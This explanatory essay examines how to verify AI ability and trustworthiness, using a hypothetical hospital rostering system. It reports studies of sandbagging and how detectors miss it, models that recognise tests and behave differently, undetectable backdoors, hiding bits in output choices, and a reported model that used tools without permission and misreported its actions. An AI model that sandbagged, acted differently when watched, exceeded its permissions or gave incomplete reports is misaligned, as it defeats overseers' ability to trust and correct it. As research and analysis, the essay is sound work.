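*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. A company might arrange it to avoid expensive safeguards, or a system might do it without the company's knowledge. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect it. A red team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on some tasks. A secret password restored those two models' full performance, so the organisers knew what they could do. The other three did not sandbag, but two had odd behaviours, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious.

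A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging. It read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used *probes* to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly. It thought each of the three honest models was more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two sandbaggers. One honest model was a small model padded to look larger, and the team suspected it partly because they expected a larger model to do better.

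In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. It caught the sandbagger it had previously recommended and cleared one honest model, but it became less suspicious of the other sandbagger. It was still right about only two of the five models.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked example from the test restored both sandbaggers' hidden performance. But the same kind of training raised one honest model's score on science questions by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The size of the improvement could also mislead, since training raised one sandbagger's score by about 35 points on a task where the password raised it by only 13.

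These results come from one blue team and, counting a practice round, ten models, which is too few to estimate detection rates. Real sandbagging could also be easier or harder to deal with. The red team built its models to fool evaluators, which may have made them harder to catch than a model that started sandbagging by accident. But training may restore performance locked behind a password more easily than performance a system withholds for reasons of its own.

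When the problems are very hard, a verifier may also have nobody on her side who can write a correct worked example. Taylor and colleagues found that examples from other tasks helped against the model that underperformed broadly, but not against the one that underperformed on a single kind of task.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did measure detection rates, for a statistical method that needs only a model's answers. The method comes from educational testing. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*, and the probability of passing is

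1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Take two questions with *a* = 1 and difficulties of −2 and 3. Whatever the test-taker's ability, passing only the hard question is e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than passing only the easy one. A model that often fails easy questions and passes hard ones may therefore be choosing which to fail.

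Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible during a test of whether they refuse harmful requests. They set their detection method so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour in only one category, and 97% of runs in which it did so only when a certain phrase appeared. When the model changed its behaviour on every question, the method flagged only 35% of runs, because a uniform change looks like a different level of ability. Also comparing the model's scores with its earlier ones raised detection to 94–97% in all three cases.

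The models in this experiment were pretending to be safer rather than less able, and they were following a simple instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the method. The false alarms would also be a problem if sandbagging were rare. If 10 of 1,000 models sandbag, a method that catches nine of them and flags 10% of the rest produces 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of the flagged models are sandbagging.

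Asking a model whether it sandbags can produce false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that one ordinary model wrongly said yes to 3 of 11 questions about sandbagging and a smaller one to 6, while three others made no such mistakes. Probes for deception vary from model to model and don't carry over well between kinds of deception, according to research cited in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

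Psychologists check whether patients may be faking memory loss by looking for scores worse than guessing would produce. Someone choosing between two colas who names the wrong one 20 times in a row has shown that she can tell them apart, just as if she had named the right one every time. A guesser would get 10 or fewer out of 100 four-option questions right about once in 7,000 tests, so a score that low suggests that the test-taker knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models told to underperform, but they didn't avoid the correct answers in this way. The check also can't catch anyone who scores at chance.

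### What an argument for inability needs

*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the standard argument that an AI system can't cause a catastrophe. A red team lists ways it might, and the developer shows that the system fails at tasks that represent them. The developer must also show that further training would have brought out any hidden ability to do these tasks, that the system will remain unable as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding ways to cause a catastrophe as the users and the system. The last condition is hard to justify, because no red team is likely to think of everything.

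The hospital should begin its argument with a record of its elicitation effort, including the tools, prompts, training, time and money it used. It should test a version of the model that doesn't refuse the test requests, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a version without the usual guardrails, access to the model's raw reasoning and instructions for setting up OpenAI's own harness. Even so, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating.

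The hospital also needs a margin for later improvement, because someone may find a better prompt. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. An argument that the model can't do a task should use the top of that range. METR judged the model a low risk for two kinds of harm, partly because it had concluded that modest improvements on an earlier model were unlikely to be dangerous. Such margins eventually disappear as systems improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first, but will eventually need evidence that systems with dangerous abilities won't cause harm.

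Easier tasks can show whether a failure is plausible. If the system can't open a file protected by the password "1234" but writes excellent network software, the hospital should investigate. But uneven ability can have an innocent explanation. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, the small reference model won or drew 97% of its games of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, which was surprisingly good compared with some larger models.

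Finally, the prover needs a reason to perform well. Suppose the hospital starts with a 50% belief that the system can break in, and thinks there is a 30% chance that an able system would hide this. If the system then fails every attempt, even on a perfect test, there is still a 23% chance that it can break in. More attempts won't reduce this figure, but incentives that cut the chance of hiding to 3% would lower it to about 3%. The hospital could pay the vendor for every weakness the system finds, although this gives the system itself a reason to try only if its training rewards such successes.

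*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model underperforms when it has an incentive to. Evaluators present harmless data-analysis questions as a test for dangerous abilities, and tell the model that it will lose some of its abilities if it gets more than 10 out of 20 right. If the model does worse when it believes this, it is disposed to sandbag, though this doesn't show that it did so on any other test. Evaluators can also seek evidence from the model's reasoning and its developer. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results.

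### Hiding an ability consistently

None of these measures rules out a system that consistently chooses what to hide. It could solve the easy tasks, fail at the hard ones, ignore the incentives and keep its intentions out of any reasoning that people can read. Evaluators would then see the same results they would see from a weaker system.

The usual reply is that this kind of concealment is difficult. The system has to judge how hard each task would be for the weaker system it is pretending to be, and make believable mistakes across many related tasks. If it has a 2% chance of giving itself away on each task, independent of the others, it has less than a 2% chance of getting through 200 tasks undetected, but with a 0.1% chance per task, that rises to 82%.

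The evidence supports this reply better for selective hiding than for broad hiding. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' method caught most models that changed their behaviour selectively, but missed most of those that changed it everywhere. Taylor and colleagues' blue team found no suspicious answers from the model that underperformed broadly. However, a system that seems bad at everything is hard to sell, and earlier scores or satisfied customers may reveal the hiding.

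### Who benefits from the result

What the hospital can conclude depends on which result the prover wanted.

| Result | The prover wants to look strong | The prover wants to look weak |
|---|---|---|
| Checked success | The system has the ability under the test conditions, if the verifier has ruled out help, leaks and luck | The same, and its full ability may be well above what it showed |
| Failure | The system probably lacks the ability with this set-up and budget, but might succeed with better ones | Very little follows without evidence of thorough elicitation and real effort |

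The system may pursue a different result from the one its operator wants. A company may also want to look strong to customers and weak to regulators, so a verifier can check what it shows customers. The hospital can ask the vendor for its sales presentations to security firms, and if one shows the same system breaking into a similar network, the 59 failures no longer support a claim that it can't.

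## What demonstrated ability says about trustworthiness

The vendor has corrected the system that deleted leave requests and wants the hospital to reconnect it to the personnel database. As evidence, it offers a new trial in which the system made a valid roster for all 200 months. To treat this as a reason for trust, the hospital would have to infer how the system will use the database from how well it makes rosters. That inference fails:

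1. Whether the system passes depends only on the rosters it hands in.
2. For any trustworthy system, there could be an untrustworthy one that hands in the same rosters during the trial and misuses the database later.
3. These two systems would pass equally often, so a pass doesn't help the hospital tell which one it has.

A trustworthy system here is one that reports honestly and stays within its permissions even when nobody can check. Correct rosters shouldn't change the hospital's estimate of whether its system is trustworthy, because the trial rewards a correct roster whatever the motive behind it. If the hospital put the odds at nine to one in the system's favour before the trial, it should put them at nine to one afterwards. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more. If he hides this very well, he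 looks as lawful as an honest trader and more effective.

Greater ability also makes misplaced trust more harmful, because people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely. Suppose a new version of the system is half as likely to misuse its access, but the hospital lets it handle ten times as much. The expected damage is then five times as great. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi reports Anthropic's remark that the model could be both its most aligned so far, meaning the one that best behaves as its developer intends, and the one whose alignment failures are most dangerous.

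### How much a record of honesty is worth

Some tests do provide evidence about trustworthiness, because an honest system and a dishonest one would tend to act differently in them. The hospital could request rosters for months when no valid roster is possible and see whether the system admits this or hands in a roster with a concealed violation. Admitting failure is better evidence of honesty than a correct answer, since a system that aimed only to look good would have reason to hide the failure.

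A hundred such tests without a dishonest report would show, with 95% confidence, that the system is dishonest in less than 3% of cases like these. But the hospital can check all of these cases, and the system may realise that. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the system is trustworthy, a 6% chance that it deceives people whenever this is convenient, and a 4% chance that it does so only when it expects nobody to check. A long clean record practically rules out the second possibility, which raises the probability that the system is trustworthy to about 96% (90/94). More tests of the same kind can't raise it any further. To become more confident, the hospital needs checks that the system doesn't expect, such as comparing the database with the nurses' own copies of their requests.

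Independent testers have begun to publish records of this kind. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan put models in 25 scenarios where they could get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring 0.8% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. This difference matters to anyone choosing a model to work unsupervised, provided the models behave the same way in real work.

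### Models that recognise a test

Models that behave well in a test may not behave the same way in real use, because they can often tell when they are being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement in which nine models had to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy.

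A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of being tested unprompted about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

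A more recent study found much higher rates. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on work that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They compared six OpenAI models' behavior in a test of whether the models respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in Codex, the company's coding assistant. The models mentioned a test in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the Codex cases.

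All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect them to behave better when they suspected a test. The reason seems to be what they thought the test was for. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about doing so, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, when a model recognises a test, its score may be too low as well as too high. Such scores can also remain useful for comparing models, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use too.

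These figures count only the suspicions that a model writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in at least some layers of all six open-weight models it examined. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. If the roster system recognised 80 of the hospital's 100 honesty tests without writing it down, and behaved well in those 80 because it knew they were tests, only the other 20 would be evidence about its unwatched behaviour, and the hospital wouldn't know which 20 they were. The upper bound on dishonesty would rise from 3% to 14%.

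A model's ability to recognize tests also makes it hard to judge whether a remedy has worked. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained the model o3 not to withhold or distort relevant information. In their tests, the rate of this behavior fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have confounded the result. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested.

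Testers can try to make their tests harder to recognise. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular benchmark, so testers can see which benchmarks need work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspect they are being tested about as rarely in simulations of real use as in real use. OpenAI adds that an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can still reveal the simulation, and that a test one generation of models found realistic may look artificial to the next.

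### A backdoor that questioning can't find

Questioning would miss some kinds of bad behaviour even if no model could recognise a test. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a *backdoor*, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. It then sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds that it is as accurate as promised.

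The backdoor can rely on a *digital signature*, a string of digits that only the holder of a private key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered model treats the least significant digits of an application as a signature on the rest. It approves the loan if the signature is valid and otherwise gives the original model's decision. To find an application on which the two models disagree, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is impractical no matter how many applications it submits. Even if it obtained doctored applications, it couldn't use them to make a new one.

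This gives a method for bringing about what the second premise of the argument at the start of this section described only as a possibility. Anyone who has a good model can build a second one that whoever holds the key can control, and no practical amount of questioning will distinguish the two.

Someone who read the altered model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore build a backdoor for two simple kinds of neural network that stays hidden even from an examiner with the full model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training method faithfully, but starts it from specially prepared numbers that nobody can tell from random ones in practice.

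The bank has remedies that don't require finding the backdoor, but each has a limit. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the company ran the agreed training method, but only if it knows which method it wants. It could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that. It could also add random noise to every application, but it would have to know roughly how large the secret changes are.

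Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a backdoor is harder to hide when the attacker has less control and can influence training only through the labels on some of the examples. If training on those examples produces a model that recognises the secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way is also too complicated for the attacker's model to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

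This helps the owner of a model who fears that somebody has tampered with the training data. It doesn't help a verifier who suspects the developer, because the developer can use methods other than labels, and an outsider usually has neither the model's weights nor any examples of the trigger. Failing to find such a backdoor by asking questions therefore isn't evidence that there is none, although nothing here suggests that an AI company has planted one.

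### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model was more able than its predecessor but less trustworthy. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests showed that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools and services without asking permission, even when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

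If OpenAI had measured only ability, GPT-6.1 Astra would have looked like an improvement. Ability and trustworthiness may even have conflicted. The model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before a task is complete, and Jain said it is difficult to train a model to persist through obstacles without exceeding its permissions.

A good record also covers only the version of a model that was tested. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports an OpenAI test based on the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permissions 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI withheld the next version, 6.1, for exceeding its permissions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The company's safety report, quoted in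 thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. Gray Swan's low figure for this model is therefore good news about one kind of dishonesty, but another kind, omitting known obstacles, had become more common.

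GPT-6.1 Astra failed the tests because it misbehaved in them. A model that behaved well in the tests and badly afterwards would have passed, so OpenAI's decision is much better evidence about the model it withheld than about the ones it released.

Evidence about how a company trained and used a model could help distinguish between systems that give the same answers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organisations access to material such as training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring records. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether models tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

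### Trusting the answer instead of the system

The hospital may not need to settle whether the system is trustworthy. It can disconnect the system from the database, send it a copy of the data each month and use only rosters that pass the check. An untrustworthy system could then refuse to help, but it couldn't get the hospital to use a roster that breaks the rules.

This is close to an old proposal called *oracle AI*, which is to build a powerful system but let it only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012. Its main weakness is that people act on the answers, so a persuasive false answer can do harm even if the system can't act directly. If people accept only answers with a certificate they can check, persuasion can no longer mislead them, at least about whether an answer is correct.

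*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a procedure called *proof-carrying output*. An authority first publishes an exact rule φ, where φ(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the output *y* complies with the rule for the signed input *x*. For an income tax, *x* would be the taxpayer's signed documents and *y* the amount due. The AI system returns *y* with a formal proof that *y* complies, and an independent program checks the proof.

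Before anyone acts on the output, the user records a commitment to the question, rule, output, proof, time and version of the checking program in a ledger that nobody can later alter. The user therefore can't invent a justification afterwards, and reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

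Unlike training a Self-Proving Model, the procedure doesn't depend on how the system learned to write its proofs. It works only for rules that a program can always evaluate, and Avni and colleagues exclude ordinary prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the rule itself. The first roster system exploited the lack of a check on its inputs when it deleted leave requests, and a formal proof would still have confirmed that its rosters complied. If each nurse signed her requests, the system couldn't alter them without being noticed, but it could still delete one unless the hospital also kept a signed count.

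### What a certificate leaves open

The AI still chooses which correct answer to give. There may be thousands of valid rosters for April, and the AI could always pick one that gives the worst shifts to a nurse who complained about the AI. If it can choose freely among 1,024 rosters, it can also use its choice to pass ten bits of hidden information to another program that reads the roster. The hospital can limit the choice by asking for the best roster by some exact measure, with a proof that no other scores higher, but that proof may be far harder to produce than the roster.

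The same freedom matters when the answers are facts. An adviser can mislead a doctor by reporting only the true results that favour one treatment, and proving each result wouldn't prevent this.

A correct answer can also be harmful to use. It is easy to verify the factors of the number that protects a bank's messages, or a working attack on a piece of software, but the certificate doesn't show whether anyone should have asked for them.

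Checking outputs one at a time can miss a harmful pattern. For example, twelve monthly rosters may each be valid but together assign one nurse to every public holiday. In July 2026, after incidents had led it to pause internal use of a model, OpenAI wrote that people overseeing long-running systems have to ask both whether each action is allowed and what outcome the whole sequence is leading toward.

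Most of what people want from an AI system, such as a tactful reply to a grieving patient, has no exact rule φ. A hospital that accepted only certified outputs would avoid many errors but would have to do most of its work without the system.

### Could a system prove that it is trustworthy?

Asking the system whether it is trustworthy achieves little, because a dishonest system would also say yes. A formal proof about the system's own program would be better evidence, even if an untrusted AI supplied it.

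Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to use such proofs to control powerful AI. AI systems would write programs together with proofs that the programs meet a specification, and special hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. A machine that makes DNA to order, for example, would work only on designs with a proof of safety. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people end up using will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the methods and write the proofs.

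No AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, but a proof applies only to what it describes. A proof that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials doesn't stop an intruder who talks a nurse into giving away her password, because he then has valid credentials. A proof about a chip describes a model of the chip, so a fault in the real one may break the guarantee.

The specification is even harder to write when the aim is to prevent harm in general. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that "don't drive humanity extinct" is complex to formalise, and suggest starting with precise requirements such as the rule about credentials. But precise rules cover only the harms somebody has foreseen, and nobody at the hospital had foreseen that the leave requests would be deleted.

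A common theoretical objection is that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Given any program Q that doesn't touch the leave requests, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes all the requests. The new program is harmful if and only if Q stops. A method that recognised every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none do.

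The hospital can avoid judging arbitrary programs by rejecting any that arrives without a proof of safety. It can require a program built to make that proof easy, for example one that contains no instruction for changing the database. It will turn away some harmless programs, but it will never have to solve the halting problem. Programmers have already produced an operating system kernel, seL4, with formal proofs of its properties, although Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan effort". Undecidability is thus a weak objection to building new systems that can be proved safe. It is more of a problem when certifying a large neural network that nobody designed with a proof in mind. Nobody has an exact statement of trustworthiness to prove about such a network either.

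### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A theorem from the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing seems at first to rule out a trustworthy AI that reasons as well as people do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider an AI system A that may answer "don't know", and give three terms exact meanings:

- A is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim.
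- A group of people *trusts* A if everyone in the group assumes that A is accurate.
- A has *human-level reasoning* if, for every problem that a person can solve with a proof, A has at least some chance of solving it.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a program stops on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G, which takes as its input another program P and a record T of A's work. It does the following:

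1. G checks whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops. If not, G stops immediately.
2. If the record is genuine, G runs P on the input (P, T), waits for the result and then gives a different result.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G always stops.

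Now suppose that A is accurate and also concludes that G always stops. Let T be the record of A's work, and give G the input (G, T). Because T is genuine, G runs itself on (G, T) and gives a different result from the one it gets. But a program can't give two different results for the same input. An accurate A can therefore never conclude that G always stops, although the people who trust A can.

The result depends heavily on the definitions. The people's advantage comes entirely from their assumption that A is accurate. If they are only 99% sure of that, their argument makes them only 99% sure that G always stops, and if A is inaccurate, their proof fails. A could also correctly say, "If I am accurate, G always stops," without contradiction. That is the same argument the people use, but it doesn't count as a solution under the theorem's definitions, because A must give an unconditional answer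 or none.

Human-level reasoning is a very strict requirement here too, since a system that solved every practical problem and failed only on G would lack it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case, and they don't claim that people reason better than AI in general. They show, however, that some obvious changes don't avoid the difficulty. If the developer teaches A the answer for G, somebody can construct a new G for the improved system. Similar results hold for systems that give probabilities, even when an error of 0.25 is allowed, and for systems that check whether programs do something harmful.

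The hospital can rely on a verified roster regardless of the theorem. The theorem matters more to someone who wants one AI system to certify the safety of all others, including programs that consult the certifier. If such a system is always right, it must decline to certify some harmless programs, including some that its users can prove harmless by assuming it is always right.
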